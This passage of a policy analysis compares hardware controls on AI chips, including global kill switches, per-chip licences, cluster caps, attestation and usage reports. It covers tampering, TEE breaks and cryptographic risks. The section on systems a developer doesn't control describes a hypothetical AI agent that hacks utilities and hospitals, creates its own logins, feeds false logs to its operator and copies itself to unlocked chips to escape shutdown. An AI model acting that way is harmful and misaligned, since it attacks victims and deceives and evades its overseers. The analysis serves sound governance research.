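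| Usage reporting | Cloud companies' records: currently deployable. Chip registers and location checks by signal delay: near-term |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some look too cautious. The rating for workload attestation partly reflects a lack of protection for jobs that use several AI chips, but Nvidia's newest racks provide that protection. The rating for built-in cluster caps also seems too cautious, since Nvidia has already sold chips with slower links to comply with export rules, though it is harder to stop an owner from adding a faster link.

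The overall order is still convincing, because governments can start collecting reports now, while every design in which the chip disables itself needs more research.

### Preventing tampering or making it visible

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware only reveals an attack, as a seal does. Hardware can also respond to tampering, for instance by deleting its keys.

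Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the grounds that no design is likely to keep out every state. *Technical Options* also concludes that states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. In 2025 only four products had the highest US security rating for this kind of protection, and all four are small cryptographic processors. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

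Making tampering visible is easier, because a seal needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. A state might open a few sealed chips without leaving a trace, but it would have trouble doing this to a whole data centre.

This argument is stronger for reports than for locks. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust that chip's reports, but the seal can't keep the chip switched off. A state that has decided to openly leave an agreement won't mind if inspectors find a broken seal. *Technical Options* therefore says that a binding commitment about future use needs hardware that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. The global switch, per-chip licences and built-in cluster caps all depend on such commitments.

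An enclosure could destroy the chip with a surge of electricity or a thin layer of material that burns at high temperature. Either method would make false alarms expensive. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about two a week. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, a false alarm could destroy all 72.

Sealed racks would also be hard to repair. If 5% of chips failed each year, the chance of all 72 chips in a rack lasting the year would be 0.95<sup>72</sup>, or about 2.5%. Designers would have to include spare chips or let technicians open the enclosure, which would give attackers an opportunity.

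CNAS suggests reaching this level of security in stages. Chipmakers would start with licences in firmware, then make chips tamper-evident, and later try to make them tamper-proof. The early versions would be useful against smugglers long before the controls were secure enough to rely on against a state.

### Why a simple lock is easier to secure

A lock that only checks permission has very little for an attacker to exploit. Petrie's blocks run no software and, in the main design, store no secret. The circuit is also small, so auditors could check it more easily.

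A guarantee processor has to do much more. It runs programs, accepts updates, and holds a private key for signing reports. It may also have to encrypt the AI chip's traffic. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting the traffic on all of an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Each extra function could also contain a mistake that attackers can exploit.

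Firmware updates can repair mistakes but also introduce them. If the manufacturer signs one flawed version of the firmware, any chip that can still load that version remains open to attack. A simple lock avoids this problem, but nobody can repair it. In April 2018, hackers published Fusée Gelée, a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold.

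Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's blocks, because circuits that resist glitching and hide secrets from power measurements take up space. The blocks in the main design hold no secrets, so they don't need the second protection. Even if protection against glitching tripled each block to 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

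The global switch needs nearly the same physical protection as the finer designs. Its lock would hold no secret, but an owner could cut it out of the circuit or send the AI chip a false signal that permission was valid. If the lock were a separate chip on the circuit board, the wire between it and the AI chip would be an easy target. The lock would therefore have to be inside the AI chip or share a sealed enclosure with it, as a guarantee processor would.

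The global switch is harder to protect than a per-chip licence in one respect, because it needs a trusted clock, which Petrie's main design does not. The switch's shared signature mainly saves software and administration, such as the servers that would otherwise sign billions of licences.

### How secure hardware has failed

Researchers have broken trusted execution environments besides Intel's SGX, and one of the breaks also affected AI chips. Ansari cites the Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe attacks as warnings, and researchers have published others since.

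| Published | Name | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Foreshadow | Intel SGX |
| December 2019 | Plundervolt | Intel SGX |
| June 2020 | SGAxe | Intel SGX |
| September 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| October 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips |

TEE.fail matters most here because the attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted keys from the server's main processor, which let them make an unprotected job on Nvidia chips look protected. A regulator that relied on reports of whether jobs were protected would have accepted a false report.

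This record most weakens the case for attestation and signed usage reports, because both depend on a private key inside the owner's machine. A lock that stores only a public key has no secret to steal, but attackers can get around it in other ways. In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming chip that slowed down when it detected cryptocurrency mining. The next month, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that fully unlocked most of the chips that had later versions of the limit.

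Nvidia's limit was only a commercial measure, and it had to recognize mining, which is harder than checking a signature. A better comparison for a well-funded lock might be the sealed cryptographic processors with the top security rating. According to *Technical Options*, nobody has publicly broken the current models, although researchers broke an older one from IBM. States would probably keep a successful attack secret, so the lack of known breaks is only weak evidence that a lock would hold against them.

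### Keys and signature methods fixed in silicon

Neither the owner nor the authorizer can replace a public key wired into a chip. Petrie's main design checks signatures with ECDSA, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures, they could issue permission to every chip that relied on them.

This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

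The statement doesn't say whether ECDSA is affected, so a chipmaker would be unwise to make ECDSA the only signature method in a permanent lock. The method has to stay secure long after the chip is designed. If engineers chose it in 2027, took three years to bring the chip to market and sold the chip for two years, and the last buyers used it for five years, the method would have to remain secure until 2037.

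Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency also urged operators to build systems that can change algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

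That advice is difficult to follow for a lock. The chip has to check who authorized the new algorithm, so it still needs some method of checking that nobody can change. Designers could build in several methods and let a signed message retire one that fails. But an owner who was using the failed method to forge permission would refuse to load the message.

Requiring several signature methods from the beginning is safer. Each of the three signers of a global switch could use a different one, so a forger would have to break all three. If one method were broken, its signer could no longer stop the chips, but the other two signers still could.

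The shared signature also makes post-quantum methods easier to use. An ECDSA signature is about 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, is 2,420 bytes. If each of Petrie's 10,000 blocks needed its own ML-DSA signature, every round of licences would come to 24 MB per chip, or 2.4 TB for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Three signatures for a global switch would total about 7 KB, however many chips used them.

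Signers also have to keep their private keys secret, and a signer's mistake can reveal a key even if the mathematics is sound. In December 2010, hackers showed that they could calculate a private key for Sony's PlayStation 3 because Sony had reused a number that should have been different for each ECDSA signature. The weekly signatures of a global switch would be public, so anyone could exploit the same mistake.

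Petrie would limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys for different batches of chips. With 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 1% of the chips. A global switch can't use separate keys for each batch, because its signers could then stop one batch and leave the others running. Every chip therefore depends on the same three keys, and a thief who obtained all three could publish a message allowing every chip to run for the next 50 years.

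If the chips needed all three signatures, losing every copy of one signer's key would be just as serious, since nobody could give the chips a new public key. At $25,000 each, 20 million chips would become $500 billion of useless hardware. Reserve keys would reduce this danger but give thieves more keys to steal.

### Replacing the existing stock of chips

Older chips would lose their share of the world's AI computing power faster if the total more than doubled each year. Suppose the total grows *g*-fold each year and every new chip carries the lock from a certain date. If the total is 1 on that date, it is *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The old chips still account for 1, so the unlocked share is 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

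Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it estimated that the computing power of installed chips from all the major designers had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Growth per year | Unlocked after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | 90% locked after | 99% locked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
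| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

If growth continues at the faster recent rate, enough chips could have locks for Buterin's 90% cut after about two years, and for a 99% cut after about four. But growth might slow as data centres run short of electricity. Buyers who knew the starting date would also rush to get unlocked chips before it.

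Exemptions matter more as time passes. If a fraction *f* of new computing power has no lock, the unlocked share is *f* + (1 − *f*)/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>, which never falls below *f*. With 5% exempt, governments could not cut computing power by 99%, however long they waited.

The percentages also don't show how much computing would continue. If no old chips were retired, stopping every locked chip after three years would leave as much computing power running as the world had at the start. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips. At the speed of H100s, these could do about 2.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in a year, enough for more than 3,800 training runs the size of GPT-5's. Governments would therefore also have to shut down the old chips by law, or wait for them to wear out.

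### How many years it would take

Locked chips can start to spread only once factories are making them. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies could develop secure on-chip controls in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate of about four more years for the controls to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, so work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI systems might speed up the design work, but companies would still have to manufacture the chips and replace the old ones.

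*Technical Options* gives a wider range of 3.7 to 7.9 years. It allows one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones. Both totals run until the old chips would stop being useful for frontier development, which could be well before 99% of the world's computing power had the lock.

Chip production may also become harder to control during that time. Ansari estimates that governments could lose much of their influence over it by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers spread training across many sites. The slowest schedule would end more than two years after the earlier date.

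Some controls could arrive much sooner. Governments can collect cloud records immediately. Companies could also add a guarantee processor to existing machines by replacing the network controllers that connect servers, an approach *Technical Options* considers promising. This could help with cluster caps and workload checks, but large cloud companies already have their own network hardware and would find it costly to change.

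A firmware lock could reach chips already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* gives rough estimates of three months for a proof of concept, six months for a more robust version, and, at best, a year for deployment. The firmware could check either per-chip licences or a shared signature. The public key would be in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace the key if the signature method failed.

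The manufacturer's signing key would then become the most valuable target, since anyone who stole it could sign firmware that omits the lock. In February 2022, hackers stole certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers. Those certificates couldn't unlock AI chips, but the theft shows that even a leading chipmaker can lose signing credentials.

Owners would also have to install the update. Governments could require it by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and attestation could show which chips had it. But an owner who planned to break the rules could refuse the update and keep running the old firmware.

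## Which AI risks each design could address

Even if each design existed and worked as intended, it would address some risks better than others. This section compares the designs in six cases: a company about to train a much larger model, a popular model that starts acting dangerously, an AI system on machines its developer doesn't control, a secret state programme, criminals with an existing model, and a rule that slows AI's work on its own successors. In each case, the control has to act soon enough and on the right thing, without stopping too much harmless computing.

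### Does less compute mean less danger?

Buterin's argument for the switch depends on this premise, which has good support. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes current progress to better chips, longer training runs on more chips, and better algorithms. Finding better algorithms also takes chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more compute allows more AI researchers working in parallel and more experiments, so cutting compute would slow research as well as training.

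Better algorithms could still gradually offset a cut in compute. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the 10% of compute left after a 90% cut could be as useful as 28% of the original compute after one year and 80% after two. After a 99% cut, the remaining 1% would be only as useful as 8% after two years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments.

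Computation is also moving from training to inference. Buterin gave this in *d/acc* as a reason not to base laws on the cost of training. Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* cites estimates by the consulting firm Deloitte that inference used a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and would use two thirds in 2026. By the 2026 estimate, a control aimed only at training would leave most AI computing unrestricted. A total stop would cover both training and inference, but would also cut off more customers.

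If someone has already trained a dangerous system, governments have to focus on inference, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out. Cutting compute is then much less reliable, because running one copy of a model takes few chips. The roughly 200,000 chips left after a 99% cut could form about 2,800 groups of 72, each able to run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

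Buterin's guess that a supercomputer's abilities reach laptops in five years looks too short for some purposes and too long for others. A powerful laptop does about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, a millionth of what 100,000 H100s can do. If chips double in speed every two and a half years and algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a laptop five years from now would accomplish about 700 times as much as one today, but would still be about 1,400 times too slow to match the cluster at training.

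A switch on industrial hardware could delay the creation of a dangerous model for years, but it might keep an existing one off home computers for only about a year if recent trends continue. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single top gaming chip could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests.

### A company about to train a much larger model

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, about 150 times GPT-5's, on a million H100s. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second each, the chips would need about nine and a half months. The global switch has a delay of up to a week, so the signers could stop the run in time, but they would also stop the world's other 19 million frontier AI chips.

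A licensing authority could stop this company's chips without stopping anyone else's, but the company might also be using them to serve customers. If the authority renewed just enough licences to serve those customers, the company could drop them and use the chips for training anyway. A cluster cap would restrict large jobs and have little effect on inference unless it was very low. But the company could distribute the training across smaller clusters, so the cap would mostly make the run slower and more expensive. Workload attestation could identify the run, and a guarantee processor could stop it at an agreed size. Usage reports would show the company's total computing use rising, but not whether training was the cause.

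Stopping one training run may achieve little if the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang", a stock of better algorithms that builds up while training is on hold. When the run starts, it produces a larger jump in capability, and rivals may have stolen the algorithms by then.

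A small real-world example is Anthropic's six-week delay to the main training of its next model, during which its research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The global switch would avoid most of the overhang because it would also stop experiments.

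### A popular model that starts acting dangerously

If the developer runs the model and cooperates, software is the fastest way to stop it. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says a local hardware cutoff is also "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable.

Feldgoise and colleagues, the CSET researchers who surveyed emergency shutdowns, argue that different incidents need different switches. Even if a law let officials order a shutdown, they would still have to find out where the incident was coming from, choose the least disruptive measure that would end it, and contact whoever controlled that measure. Most of the delay could therefore come before anyone used a switch.

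The global switch is a poor fit for this case because the model could run for up to a week after the decision, and the stop would also disable every other model, including those people were using to detect and repair the damage. Ma and Forzani reject whole-chip kill switches because some threats don't call for a complete halt and a shutdown disrupts other jobs on the same system. Withholding licences from individual chips would disrupt less, but it could still stop other models, since a cloud company may use the same chip for several models in one day.

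A cluster cap would have almost no effect on a finished model. If the developer refused to act, workload attestation would be more useful, because a regulator could list the dangerous model's hash and see which chips were running it. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a list of banned models would be easy to evade. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but every harmless new model would have to wait for approval.

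### A system on machines its developer doesn't control

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on US law, gives a hypothetical example. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. The resulting AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new logins for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The developer can't shut it down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines.

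The Brown report sets out six responses, in order of escalation:

1. The developer or the firm detects the problem through monitoring.
2. The developer or a cloud company voluntarily cuts the system's network connection and cancels its logins.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site.
5. The government forces network companies to disconnect the site.
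6. The government or the utility cuts the site's electricity.

Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly. If private companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, which takes time. Once the grid connection was cut, backup power could keep the site running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost grid power. The report concentrates on moderately dangerous systems because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency.

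The global switch has its clearest advantage here. Its signers could stop the system without finding it, and backup generators wouldn't keep it running. But someone would have to notice the problem first. If the false logs fooled the signers as well as the firm, the signers would keep signing every week.

Even after the messages stopped, the AI system would have up to a week to copy itself to chips without the lock. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can find it. The same is true of a chip switch. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests requiring each chip to receive a message every minute, which would remove most of the delay but greatly increase the risk of accidental stops.

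With per-chip licences, once investigators knew which rented chips the system was using, the authority could refuse to license only those chips. Cutting the power would also affect the data centre's other customers. Attestation might not flag the system, because the firm declared it as a legitimate product. Usage reports would at least show who was renting the chips.

### A secret state programme and Krueger's inference-only chips

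A state that hides chips will probably also try to remove their locks. If it succeeds, neither the global switch nor per-chip licences will stop its programme, and reports won't cover the hidden chips.

A total pause can improve a cheater's position. Suppose a state has 100,000 hidden, unlocked chips, about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million. If governments cut the world's compute by 99%, the hidden chips will make up about half of what still runs. The state's share will rise without any gain in its computing power because its rivals will have given up nearly all of theirs. Governments would therefore need to find hidden chips before a long pause, even if they trusted the switch.

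The state would struggle to add to its stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no one can make frontier AI chips in secret today, because the factories are too large and complex to hide. If governments couldn't track a factory's output, they could halt production there. This would work before every chip had a lock, but it would also cut off new chips for harmless uses.

*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) bases its policy on controlling chip production. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development. He argues that stopping new data centres isn't enough and that governments have to target the chips. Under the "hardwired" pause that he and a team of 26 researchers propose, factories would stop making chips that can train AI and make inference-only chips instead,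 which can only run approved models. Someone who stole or smuggled one still couldn't use it to train a model.

This proposal addresses the main drawback of the global switch, since hospitals and banks could keep using approved models during the pause. It also wouldn't depend on weekly signatures. But someone would have to decide which models to approve, and an approved model might still help researchers invent better algorithms, which they could save for the end of the pause or use on hidden training chips.

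The older chips are the bigger problem. Krueger says his team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips, leaving at most about 20,000 of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million, 50 times as many, to remain unaccounted for. Governments that can demand sales records should find more chips than researchers working from public documents, which may explain some of the gap. Even 20,000 H100s could repeat GPT-5's training run in about three months, so Krueger's plan would still need inspectors and intelligence agencies.

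### Criminals using an existing model

If a gang uses a company's online AI service to write convincing fraud messages or find weaknesses in software, the company can close the gang's account. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention blocking network addresses, restricting access to the model, and disconnecting chips. The company can act within minutes of recognizing the gang, with almost no effect on other customers.

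If the developer has published the weights, the gang can run its own copy. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, argues that removing a model's safety training costs almost nothing compared with the original training, and that no known technique makes published weights resistant to such changes. New limits on training would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

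If a criminal gang were running copies of an AI model, the global switch would stop the copies on industrial chips, but not any on a gaming computer. Hardly anyone would shut down the world's AI services to stop one gang. A licensing authority could refuse to license the gang's own chips, but only after investigators had identified them. If the gang rented chips, the refusal would mostly hurt the cloud company and its other customers.

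Chip controls can do little about AI-enabled fraud because it takes so little computing. Workload attestation wouldn't solve the problem, since the same model can produce a fraudulent invoice and a real one with the same amount of computation. Customer records are more useful because police could use them to trace the fraud to an account and find out who paid for that account.

### A waiting period before AI helps build AI

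Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a narrower limit on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. But he wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Under his proposed law, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't help improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

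A global switch can't enforce a rule that, during a waiting period, allows a new model to answer customers' questions but not to help the company's researchers. Identical copies of the model could be doing the two kinds of work on neighboring racks, and stopping every chip would block both. A cluster cap wouldn't distinguish between them either.

A per-chip licence could come closer if it named the permitted model, as the licence in *Resourced Authority* does. The company's research chips would then have licences only for older models. But the researchers could still query the new model through an ordinary customer account.

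Workload checks might enforce the wait, though they would have to cover much more than the new model. In his November post on compute disclosures, Lifland explains that auditors would have to confirm that:

- no internal job is running the restricted model;
- the company has correctly separated internal jobs from customers' jobs;
- nobody is using the customer service, or a rival's, to do the company's AI research;
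- all of the company's chips are in the records.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a similar problem. Inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor virtually all of the relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such checks could begin with company records. The company would log each job's chip-hours, who ran it and, for inference, which model it used. It would classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them.

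Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak against a company under pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough for more than 800 groups of 72. A company could run a large team of AI researchers within that margin of error, so the checks might be much better at enforcing a limit on total research than a ban on using one model.

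The benefit would also be modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already available, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. Both estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't independently confirm each other.

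Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström calls the commitment inadequate and optimistically assumes that six more model generations remain before the critical point. Six full waits would total 84 days.

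Dean and Larsen prefer to limit the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. When announcing the proposal, they roughly estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) suggests that combining a cap with a waiting period would be best if politics were no obstacle, because the cap takes effect immediately and the waiting period has longer-term benefits.

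Both rules require trustworthy records of what the chips are doing and penalties for companies that don't comply, but neither requires a lock in the chip.

### Would anyone use a total stop?

A switch that stops hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories might do so much harm that nobody would ever use it. The signers would have to accept certain, immediate losses to prevent an uncertain danger. If they waited for clear proof of the danger, they might act too late. A company that expected them to hesitate would also have little reason to fear the switch.

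Current incentives support this argument. Vermeer told Hall that these incentives discourage people from using a kill switch, even one that would be trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei opposes a pause even though he wants AI development to slow down. *The Closing Window* treats switching off all AI chips as a last resort for states that can't trust other checks, because losing inference would make restraint a significantly greater sacrifice.

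A last resort that people rarely use can be very expensive and still be reasonable against a very large danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one-year pause costs 2% of a year's world output and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost ten years' output. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.4%.

Governments have also accepted severe disruption in emergencies. On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and closed the country's airspace to civilian flights for about two days. In 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses for months to slow Covid-19. But in both cases people were already dying. Buterin wants the signers to act on warning signs and keep the chips off for a year or two, which would be much harder to defend to the public.

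Patient records and bank accounts would mostly stay available because they run on ordinary processors, which the switch wouldn't affect. Services that use AI to read scans or detect fraud would stop, and the disruption will grow as more organizations depend on them. Hospitals could prepare by keeping staff who can do the work without AI, but they would have to pay those staff every year, even if the signers never used the switch.

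The objection that the switch would go unused also overlooks that any one of the three signing bodies can stop the chips under Buterin's scheme. The switch would go unused only if all three chose not to use it. This argument is strongest when a company is about to train a model that could threaten everyone and milder measures have failed. It is weak when the threat is a criminal gang or a misbehaving product, because milder measures would work faster.

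### The six cases compared

| Case | Global switch | Per-chip licence | Cluster cap | Workload attestation | Usage reporting | Software or power shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger training run | In time, but stops all other equipped chips | In time, but may also cut off the company's customers | Makes the run slower and more expensive at little cost to most inference | Identifies the run; a guarantee processor could stop it | Gives early warning, but can't confirm training | Quick and cheap if the company cooperates |
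| Popular model acting dangerously | Up to a week late, at the highest cost | Up to one licence period late; also stops other models on the chips | Almost no effect | Finds unaltered copies; someone still has to act | Little help | Software can work within hours at low cost |
| System its developer doesn't control | No need to find it, but it has up to a week to escape to unlocked chips | Precise, once investigators identify the chips | Almost no effect | May show only a declared product | Shows who rents the chips | Software may fail; cutting power is legally slow, and backup power may defeat it |
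| Secret state programme | Works only on chips with intact locks; gives unlocked chips a larger share | Works only on chips with intact locks, but can single them out | Hinders large runs if the built-in cap is intact | No effect on hidden chips | No effect on hidden chips | Requires finding the site and gaining control of it |
| Criminals using an existing model | Out of proportion, and misses gaming computers | Works only after investigators identify the chips; may hurt other customers | No effect | Can't distinguish crime from normal use | Customer records can help police | Best option for online services; can't recall published weights |
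| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Can't separate research from customer use | Partial, if licences name the permitted model | Can't separate research from customer use | Best fit, but auditors must account for nearly all computing | Totals aren't enough without a breakdown by use | The company can block its own researchers, but outsiders need proof |
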